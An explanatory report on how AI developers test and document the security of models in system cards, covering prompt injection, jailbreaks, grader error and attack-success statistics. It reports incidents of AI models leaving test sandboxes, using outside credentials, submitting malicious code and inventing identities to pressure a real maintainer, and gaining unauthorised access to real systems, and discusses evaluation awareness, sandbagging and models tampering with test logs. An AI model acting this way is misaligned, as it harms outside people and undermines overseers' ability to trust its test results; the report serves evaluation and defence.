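# Documented security evidence and AI deployment decisions

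## Model cards, system cards and the decisions they serve

AI developers test their models before release and publish part of what they find, mostly in model cards and system cards. A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card is longer, usually comes out on the day of release, and covers the model together with the protections and product around it. Developers use the test results to decide whether to release a model and on what terms. Customers and governments rarely see the tests themselves, so they rely largely on the published documents.

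Suppose a developer has built an agent, a model that can act through software tools as well as answer questions. It reads a user's email and any web pages it needs, and it can send messages, move files and log in to the user's accounts. In testing, instructions hidden in web pages sometimes took control of it. May the developer release it with that access?

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers a product with a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to outside sources such as Google Drive. OpenAI released the product, but limited the terminal's network access and added safeguards for the larger audience.

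Test results narrow such a question but don't settle it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6, a later OpenAI model, rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content, where an email agent gets nearly everything it reads. Models also differ widely. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the testing company Gray Swan found that hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and an Nvidia model 94.3% of the time. Even 2.3% may be too high for an agent that can move money, while a higher rate might be tolerable for one that only drafts summaries for a person to read.

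### What the tests measure

Security behaviour is how a model acts when someone attacks it, when someone asks it to help with an attack, and when a task gives it a reason to exceed its authorisation. A model can do well in one of these situations and badly in another.

A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, to redirect it from the user's task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message might contain, in white text on a white background, an order to forward the latest bank statement to a stranger. A resistant assistant writes the summary and does not forward the statement. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt to make the model give help that its training taught it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. The two attacks need different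 defences because the user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accordingly treats them under separate headings. Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which is close to useless unless they also say whether they counted per attempt or per attacker, and how many attempts each attacker had.

A model's skill at attacking software is useful to both defenders and criminals. If a shop owner gives a model her web shop's code and asks whether a stranger could break in, the model might find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, which a criminal could also use. A high score on a test of this skill is therefore both a selling point and a warning. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported an internal OpenAI test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and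 its V8 engine, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. As a result, OpenAI tightened its default limits on high-risk requests and conceded that this would hinder some legitimate research.

A scope violation is an action that the user or the operator (the business running the product) did not authorise, whether or not anyone attacked the model. For example, an agent asked to book a flight for under €300 might find none, open a colleague's saved account and spend his loyalty points. Anthropic tests for something similar with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running software. A model can solve most of them only by getting out of the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials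 or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Better conduct may not explain the whole fall, because Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected a test. Anthropic concedes that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Scope violations have also involved real people. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes a July 2026 exercise in which Mythos 5 had to fetch protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. Anthropic, which had switched off the safeguards it uses on general release, said the attempt failed.

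Safeguards are the protections a developer puts around a model, such as classifiers that screen requests, monitors, access limits and account checks. Different safeguards can turn one model into two quite different products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Help Net Security notes that when Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A document that described only the shared model would therefore mislead readers about at least one of the products.

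### How the documents grew

The original model card was designed for simpler models. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages to accompany each released model, in response to failures that had surfaced only in use. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. She and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no document in which to look this up.

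Their card has nine fields:

- model details, such as developer, date and version
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors that may change performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results broken down by the chosen factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to inform decisions from the start. Developers would use them to compare models, organisations to decide on adoption, policymakers to learn how a system might fail, and people harmed by a model to seek remedies. They wrote little about security, mentioning adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system fail, as a separate tool that could complement the card, alongside third-party audits. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's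 integrity, a weakness that remains in longer documents.

Four years later, Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) widened the subject from the model to the product. Meta pointed out that the same image classifier may flag harmful content in one system and help choose which posts people see in another. The classifier's own card cannot show which use applies or what an error would lead to. Meta's pilot described how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed, and the company later issued 22 such cards for Facebook and Instagram. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point for business customers, comparing the model to an engine that goes nowhere without a chassis and steering. Meta also recognized that a full account of how a system works can help people attack it, a problem that is more acute for security information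 than for anything else on a card.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, applied the system view to a general-purpose language model and focused on safety. It ran to 60 pages, according to *GPT-4*, a LessWrong post from the time. It covered usage policies, access controls and abuse monitoring as well as the model itself, and OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe for harm. Its most useful addition was probably the comparison between an early version with minimal protections and the version OpenAI launched. This gave readers an idea of how dangerous the early version was and how much of that danger the protections had removed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had "cherry picked" its examples and that the card was not comprehensive.

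Since then the cards have become very long. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a LessWrong review of Anthropic's June 2026 card, gives its length as 319 pages. OpenAI's Astra card has whole chapters on robustness, alignment (which includes obeying restrictions) and monitorability. Monitorability is roughly whether an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's actions and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

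Cards also change after publication. On OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site, addenda and updates appear alongside new cards. The Astra card's change log (OpenAI, 2026) lists an appendix, dated 29 September, on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the same model. The card was 26 days old when this appendix added a product quite like the email agent. Anyone who cites a card as grounds for a decision should also give the version's date.

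Anthropic has moved part of the argument into a separate document, its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, which system cards can then cite. The report covers several models and sets out numbered claims and sub-claims, a section on limitations and an overall assessment of risk. This makes it close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cites the report for the overall finding that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) is low.

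### From a run to a decision

Every figure in these documents comes from a series of steps, and information is lost at each one. For example, in one run of a test on the email agent, a tester fills an inbox with twenty messages, hides an injection in one and asks the agent for a summary. The software stores the prompts, outputs, visible reasoning, tool calls and their results in a behavioural log. The log of a single run is called a transcript.

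A transcript omits any internal computation that the model did not write out as reasoning, and any effect on outside systems that no tool reported. The run may also be atypical, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or sandbag (underperform on purpose).

Next, a person or a program grades the transcript, typically as a success or a failure for the attacker. One agent overlooked the hidden order, another spotted it and warned the user, and a third tried to obey but mistyped the address. All three count as failed attacks, even though the third agent would be unsafe to trust with a bank account. Grades can also omit much more serious events. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own stored transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*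 reports that in three cases a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation. A score for solving the exercise does not record whose computer the model broke into. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and gave the recent incident disclosures as the reason.

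To write the card, the developer selects scores, averages them and summarizes them in words. The card may reduce the test conditions to a phrase, which can matter more than the score. Anthropic mentions that it tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so those results do not show how the model will behave for customers. Cards can also contain mistakes. OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark 19 days after Astra's release because it had misconfigured the earlier test. Gray Swan (2026) complains that the leading laboratories keep a large part of their safety data private. The company sells evaluations and has an interest in making this claim, but the cards themselves give little reason to doubt it.

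The last loss of information occurs when decision-makers use the card. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, describes how a sentence can sound like a conclusion about safety while resting on a narrow benchmark or a limited round of attacks by testers. Decision-makers tend to remember the sentence without the evidence behind it. They may also be deciding about a system that differs from the one tested. If the developer tested the agent with a browser and a mailbox, and a customer also connects it to the payroll system, the customer can learn little from the published attack success rate about how much harm a successful attack could now do.

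### Who decides what

The developer decides first and has the most evidence. It can release the email agent with full access, restrict it, withhold it, or withdraw it later. To restrict it, the developer might let the agent read mail but require the user's approval before it sends any, or admit only vetted customers. Large developers commit themselves in advance through a safety framework, their published rules on thresholds, required safeguards and who decides. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards.

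A model can reach a threshold and still be released. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, that it was being released that day, and that the company had significantly strengthened the protections. A less dramatic result can also change the terms of a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI changed the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after it saw jailbreak resistance get worse.

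Customers decide whether to adopt a model and, just as important, what to connect it to. A company that doubts the injection figures can still use the agent on a mailbox that holds nothing sensitive. The company's position is harder with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, because the customer has to supply the surrounding safeguards. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told reporters that such a customer wants to know the model has reasonable alignment built in by default. Comparing models is laborious because developers' documents have no common structure or format, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues found. Customers are also free to ignore a card. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) observes that existing cards describe how developers built and tested a system but set no binding rules for its use, and he proposes a machine-readable card that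 would set them.

Governments can demand information, restrict a model or fine its developer, under legal duties that differ from place to place. They can also act on short notice. In June 2026, Kumari reports, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, which forced Anthropic to suspend access. By the end of the month the government had lifted the controls, allowing wider release of Fable 5 and restoring Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved US organisations. Some governments have their own testers, so officials need not rely wholly on the developer's account. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release, as did METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Both are outside assessors, meaning people or bodies not employed by the developer who test the model or examine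 the developer's records.

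## Recording a security test so that others can check it

An outside assessor can check a developer's figure by running the test again or by reading what happened the first time. Both depend on how much the original testers wrote down. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers in a safety evaluation measured and what claims that supports. Her example is a paper that claims a treatment suppresses the production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. The cells may instead be breaking the protein down faster. In a security test, most of the alternative explanations lie in the set-up, so the record has to describe the set-up in enough detail for a sceptic to find them.

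### What the record should contain

The record should give the model's exact version and date, along with settings such as how much reasoning the testers allowed. A product name is not precise enough, because developers save many checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different stages of training, and they may test one and release another. If testers measured a low attack success rate on a checkpoint from early October but customers get one from November, the result describes a model that customers can't use.

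The test record should also list whether each safeguard was on or off. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, notes that some evaluations run with the standard safeguards disabled to measure the model's baseline behaviour. As with Anthropic's agent tests of Opus 5.5, the results do not carry over to customers. When the safeguards are on, a reader may credit the model with resistance that came from a classifier in front of it. That mistake matters a great deal to a customer who plans to run the model without the classifier.

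The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can also make a test result misleading. One line telling the agent to ignore orders found on web pages might account for much of its resistance to attack, and a customer who writes a new prompt would lose that line without knowing it had mattered. The testers should therefore store the prompt's full text, not just a description of it.

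Tools and network access determine what an attack could have achieved. An agent that has no way to send messages cannot forward a bank statement, even if an injection has taken it over completely, and a careless grader will count that as resistance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, added that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance. Test environments also change over time. Ryan reports that after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and began monitoring web-search tests in real time. If one model is tested before such a change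 and another after it, part of the difference in their results may come from the change.

The record should state the type of attacker and the resources they had. Stock injections copied from the internet are a much weaker test than attacks by a skilled person who has a week, knows the system prompt and can revise each attempt after seeing the last one fail. Without this information, readers can easily mistake resistance to the tested attacks for resistance to attacks in general.

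A model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, so repeated runs reduce the chance that a result is due to luck. Testers should count runs separately from distinct test items, because 1,000 repetitions of one injection reveal little about any other injection. As a rough guide, Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. That guidance is for research on AI's effects on users' wellbeing, and a security tester looking for rare failures may well need more items.

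Testers also discard runs, often for good reasons such as a crashed browser. But an injection that traps the agent in a loop until time runs out can look like a technical fault, and discarding that run would hide a partly successful attack. Testers should write the exclusion rules before the test and report how many runs each rule removed.

The record also needs a field for the grader, which the next part covers. The last field is the full transcripts, which let someone else regrade the test and find errors in all the other fields. A correction to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card shows why transcripts are useful. Anthropic had reported a score of 86.81% for a set-up with several agents on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved checking process then flagged 11 answers that the model had reached by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked those routes and reran the problems,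 and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell only to 86.57%, but nobody could have known in advance that the correction would be so small.

Here is a complete record for an invented test of a browser agent, which shops online for a user and has the user's home address on file.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a hidden order on a web page make the agent send the user's address to a stranger's site? |
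| Model | Checkpoint of 2 October, medium reasoning effort; the version planned for release dates from 9 October |
| Safeguards | Injection classifier off; user approval before submitting forms off |
| System prompt | Production text, version 12, stored in full |
| Tools and network | Browser that can click, type and submit forms; copies of 100 shopping sites on a closed network; no internet |
| Attacker | Two testers with three days and knowledge of the system prompt; ten hidden orders, fixed before the test |
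| Runs | 1,000 (each order once on each site) |
| Grader | Another developer's model with a written rubric; any attempt to send the address counts as a failure; two people read every flagged run |
| Exclusions | 12 crashes before the page loaded; testers repeated all 12 |
| Result | 28 runs flagged, 8 confirmed, about 10 failures estimated |
| Transcripts | All 1,012 in write-once storage |

The headline result would be an attack success rate of about 1% per attempt. According to the record, however, the test used an older checkpoint without its main protections, and the attackers could not adapt. The released product might resist attacks better because of the classifier, or worse if the attacker is more persistent. The developer should at least repeat the test on the version of 9 October.

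### Grading and grader error

The simplest grader is a rule-based program that checks whether the stranger's site received the address. It gives the same answer every time, but it will miss an agent that sent the address in coded form or tried to send it and failed. People notice these cases, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, so two people should grade the same transcripts independently and report how often they agreed.

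Developers increasingly use a third kind of grader, another model that reads the transcript and applies a written rubric. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an example from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model privately treated the situation as a test and acted on that, and the card reports the percentage of transcripts that scored 6 or higher. If Anthropic had set the cut-off at 5 or 7, the percentage might have been different for the same behaviour. A reader therefore needs the scale and the cut-off as well as the percentage.

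For model graders, Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations sensibly recommends splitting a vague overall score into separate pass-or-fail questions, comparing the grader's answers with expert labels and reading a sample of transcripts by hand. It also lists using a model to grade itself or a related model as a common flaw, since the grader may miss the same problems as the model under test. In injection tests, the grader also reads the injection, so a weak grader may follow a hidden instruction to report that nothing went wrong.

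Even a grader that seems good can produce an inaccurate figure when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 runs in the invented test were real failures, and the grader catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs.

| | Real failures | Other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 20 | about 28 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 970 | about 972 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

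The grader reports about 28 failures, of which only 8 are real. False alarms outnumber the real failures it catches because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to the 990 runs that didn't fail, while only 10 runs did. This also makes it harder to compare models. If the next version of the agent halved the real failures to 5, the same grader would report about 24, and the improvement would look trivial. When failures are common, the grader undercounts them instead. With 300 real failures, it would report about 254.

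To correct the figure, people first read all 28 flagged transcripts and find the 8 real failures. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the 2 misses. Reading a random sample of 100 of the 972 unflagged runs would probably not find them either. Instead, the testers can collect transcripts that people have already confirmed as failures, perhaps from earlier tests, and see how many the grader catches. If it catches 80 out of 100, they divide the 8 confirmed failures by 0.8 to estimate 10 failures in total.

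If nobody has time to read the flagged runs, a formula can stand in for the reading:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, (2.8% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) gives the correct rate of about 1%. But if the false-alarm rate were 2.5%, the same 28 flags would imply only about 4 failures. When failures are rare, reading the flagged transcripts is therefore much safer than relying on the formula. Both methods assume that the confirmed failures resemble those in the new test. If the confirmed failures were more blatant, the grader's true catch rate is lower and the estimate of 10 is too low.

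The model under test can also influence the software that runs the test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped debug the infrastructure that tested it, but the disclosure alone doesn't let a reader judge whether the help affected any score. A misaligned model could use such access to make its own results look better, and even an honest one could "fix" a test in a way that suits its own habits. But debugging does make tests more accurate, and a developer short of time will be reluctant to do without the model's help. A reasonable compromise is to keep every version of the test code, mark which changes a model wrote, have a person review them, and rerun a sample of the tests on code that the model never touched.

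### Anthropic's advice of November 2026

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Those scores help determine whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards it gets, and what the next round of safety training should address, so a flaw in an evaluation can affect all three decisions.

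Much of the advice concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Ryan relays Anthropic's example of a test that scores a model on how often it refuses questions about suicide and self-harm. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score but would not direct anyone in a crisis towards human help. Anthropic therefore wants testers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. Injection testing has the same problem, because an agent that refused to open any web page would have an attack success rate of zero. A useful record of the browser agent would also show how often it completed the shopping.

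*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) divides validity into several kinds, two of which apply directly here. A test has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases, and ten hidden orders written by two people probably don't cover them all. It has criterion validity if its results agree with an established standard. In security, that standard might be the rate of successful attacks on the product in use, which a developer often learns only after release.

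Anthropic also warns that small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and what order the options appear in, can change results. It recommends pairing measurement specialists with subject experts. It also recommends testing long conversations as well as single prompts, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may produce harmful information by the fifth. Testers should document their settings so that others can reproduce the results. Ryan's three priorities are to define what the test should measure before running it, to validate AI graders against human judgment, and to report uncertainty so that readers can tell improvement from noise.

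This is good advice, and most of it would be familiar to an experimental psychologist, but it fits some security tests better than others. Anthropic summarises a safety evaluation as the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" That suits a jailbreak or an injection better than a scope violation, because an agent may gradually exceed its authorisation over a hundred steps without any single input that a tester could point to. Anthropic's own reporting could also improve. One day before the advice appeared, cheema complained that confusing wording and incomplete results in the Mythos 5.2 card made it unclear how often the model had recognised a test.

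### Reporting standards and log formats

Several bodies have tried to standardise such records, though mostly for other kinds of test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, beginning with benchmarks in chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria, grouped in six categories and accompanied by "gold standard" examples, cover what an evaluation tests, how the developer conducts it and how the results inform decisions. Developers can use the standard as a checklist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three model reports from spring 2025. All three predate the standard, so a gap in one shows what information readers lacked, not that the developer broke a commitment.

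Most of what STREAM covers also applies to security tests. Readers of an injection result need to know which threat the test represents, how the developer ran it and what decision depended on it. But an attacker adapts to the agent's responses, unlike a fixed set of biology questions. A security version would therefore have to add the attacker's budget and knowledge, the agent's tools and the state of each safeguard.

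The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is drafting broader guidance, AI 800-2, which aims to make evaluations of language models more valid, transparent and reproducible. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers at Princeton University responded that the draft concentrates on capabilities, although NIST says in it that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. They urged NIST to widen the scope and treat reliability as an objective in its own right, since accuracy is not enough. This is particularly important in security, because an agent that resists the same injection nine times out of ten has a respectable average, but an attacker who can try ten times will probably get through.

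A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, has an even narrower scope. It excludes red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and evaluations of agents. The browser test is almost entirely a combination of the two. The document says its practices still apply to many evaluations of agents, but these raise extra questions about the agent's reliability, the design of its scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools) and the configuration of the sandbox. A security tester can use the general rules on versions, settings and reproducibility but has to look elsewhere for the rest.

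A reporting standard guides the person who writes the report, while a log format determines what the software saves during the test. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, writes a structured log for each evaluation. The log contains the task, the model's name and settings, any errors, the overall results and, for each test item, the messages, tool calls and scores. A viewer lets people read the runs one by one. The framework can also apply a new grader to a stored log without running the model again, which makes the correction for grader error much easier. These features are also useful for security tests. However, Inspect cannot automatically capture anything on the developer's side of the connection, such as a classifier that screens requests before they reach the model, so the tester has to find out about it and add it to the record.

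### Storing transcripts and deciding who may read them

A transcript is weak evidence if someone could have edited it after the test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. According to The Indian Express, one guideline is to make agents' transcripts tamper-proof, for instance by keeping them in write-once storage accounts, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident and nobody edits them by accident. This also makes it harder for an agent to hide what it did. The guidelines do not cover deployed models, but the same reasons apply to tests before a release, when a developer with a launch date has its own motive to make the record look better.

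Write-once storage prevents anyone, even an administrator, from changing or deleting a file until a set date. It protects the file only after it arrives. If the browser agent altered the log before it was stored, the storage would preserve the falsified version, so the logging program has to run outside the agent's sandbox and send each step as it happens. Write-once storage also does not reveal a run that nobody logged. Numbering the planned runs in advance helps, because an unlogged run then leaves a gap in the numbers.

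The developer can also compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and give the hashes to an outside assessor on the day of the test. If the assessor receives the transcripts a year later, she can compute the hashes again and check that the files have not changed.

Graders need the test transcripts, and an incident investigator may need them urgently, but most employees don't need to see the transcripts or the attacks in them. A sensible policy gives each role only the access it needs, records who opened which files, and prevents the team whose model is being tested from controlling the archive.

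Publishing every log would be a mistake. Transcripts from real use contain people's mail, addresses and account details, and even a test can pick up information about outsiders if an agent reaches the internet. Transcripts may also contain working exploits or successful injections, which an attacker could copy before the developer fixes the weakness. Publication can also spoil the test, since a later model may train on the answers or find them through a web search.

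Readers of the card cannot regrade runs that are kept secret. Developers already share many details of their evaluations with selected bodies such as national AI safety institutes, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* observes, but wider reporting would let more experts find faults in the methods. For the browser agent, the developer could publish the completed record, the rubric and a few redacted transcripts, including some of the confirmed failures. It could also let an assessor choose other transcripts at random from the full archive, because a developer who picks every sample can easily pick flattering ones.

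## Counting attacks and stating the uncertainty

The browser agent in the invented test failed in about 1% of attempts, which is the success rate for an attacker who gets one try. An attacker who can try 200 times against the same agent is much more likely to succeed. Developers report both kinds of result as an "attack success rate".

### One attempt or many

A scenario pairs a task for the agent, such as summarising mail, with a goal for the attacker, such as obtaining a bank statement. The rate per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. The rate per attacker is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds, where k is the number of attempts the attacker is allowed.

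A simple formula connects the two rates if every attempt has the same chance p of success and no attempt affects another. The attacker then fails only if all k attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k, so:

rate per attacker = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The card for GPT-6 Astra gives a per-attempt result. OpenAI attacked the model with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built for such tests, and placed the malicious instructions in outside content. OpenAI reports that the average share of queries in which the model resisted the attack rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The lower figure matches the 3.77% failure rate that TechRepublic gave for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures therefore fell from 377 to 21 per 10,000 attacked queries, a factor of about 18.

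An attacker with one try has a 0.21% chance of succeeding against Astra. With 200 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9979^200, or about 34%, compared with 99.95% for the older model. Astra is a large improvement whether the attacker gets one try or 200, but a 34% chance is still hard to accept for an agent that can move money.

Testers also have to decide what counts as an attempt. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted only the injections that the model viewed. Otherwise, an agent that never reached the malicious page would have scored as resistant.

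### Why the formula overshoots

Real attempts are not independent, and the card for Opus 4.6 shows how much this matters. Anthropic tested the model as an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking, a setting that allows longer reasoning. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. With safeguards, the figures were 9.7% and 57.1%.

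If the attempts had been independent, a 17.8% success rate per try would have risen above 78.6% by the eighth attempt and to nearly 100% long before the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only 78.6%, most likely because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. All the 200-attempt shares in this test are multiples of one-fourteenth, and Anthropic's later card for Opus 5 gives the number of scenarios as 14. So 78.6% almost certainly means that attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed all 200 times in the other 3.

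If an attack works half the time in two of ten scenarios and never works in the other eight, its average success rate per attempt is 10%. With p = 10% and k = 200 attempts, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a near-certain chance of success. In fact, the attacker breaks two scenarios almost at once and never breaks the other eight. More generally, the formula is concave in p when k is above 1, so averaging its results over scenarios with different values of p always gives a lower figure than applying it to the average p.

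Other published results show the same pattern. The Decoder reported that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. The last two rows of the table come from a newer Gray Swan test, for which Anthropic published results in the Opus 5 card.

| Model and test | One attempt | Budget (k) | Observed at k | Formula at k |
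|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | 57.1% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who sees why one attempt failed may make the next one better, so the chance of success rises during the campaign and the formula's estimate is too low. In these tests, the differences between scenarios seem to matter more, since every observed figure is below the prediction. The 34% for Astra therefore illustrates what a small rate can add up to and is not a forecast.

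In computer use with extended thinking, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.54% of the time without safeguards, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives both counts for three settings, shown here with extended thinking:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
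| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0%, 0 of 129 |

In coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without safeguards, coding and computer use have nearly the same attack success rate per attempt, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the coding scenarios and in only one computer-use scenario. That scenario accounts for all 15 successes in the 2,800 computer-use attempts (0.54%). A customer whose product resembles it faces a success rate of 7.5% per attempt, about fourteen times the published average.

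Anthropic reports that its next model, Opus 5.5, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But in coding and computer-use settings, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, so better resistance to injection evidently doesn't also mean better resistance to misuse.

### Intervals for rare failures

A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate but does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below Astra's 0.21% would take more than 1,400 clean runs.

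The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a test in which, with safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/129, or 2.3%, on the share of similar scenarios that an attacker with ten attempts could break. This bound assumes that the 129 are a random sample of the situations users meet. Anthropic chose them for the quality of their attacks, so ordinary web pages are probably less dangerous, but a new kind of attack might do better than any in the set. "Solved" is too strong, although the fall from 11 broken scenarios to none when the safeguards were turned on is impressive.

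When a test finds only a few failures, an exact interval is better than the usual "plus or minus" formula, which can give a negative lower limit. Suppose a test finds 2 failures in 500 independent runs, an observed rate of 0.4%. The exact 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, 2 or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, 2 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is nearly 30 times the lower limit, so a reader who sees only "0.4%" will be far too confident in it.

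A rate has to be reported with the number of runs. OpenAI gives Astra's rate on the GPT-Red injection test without the number of queries. If 21 failures occurred in 10,000 independent queries, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.13% to 0.32%. If 2 occurred in 1,000, the rate would be nearly the same, but the interval would be about 0.02% to 0.7%. OpenAI does report 95% intervals for its jailbreak results on fixed prompts.

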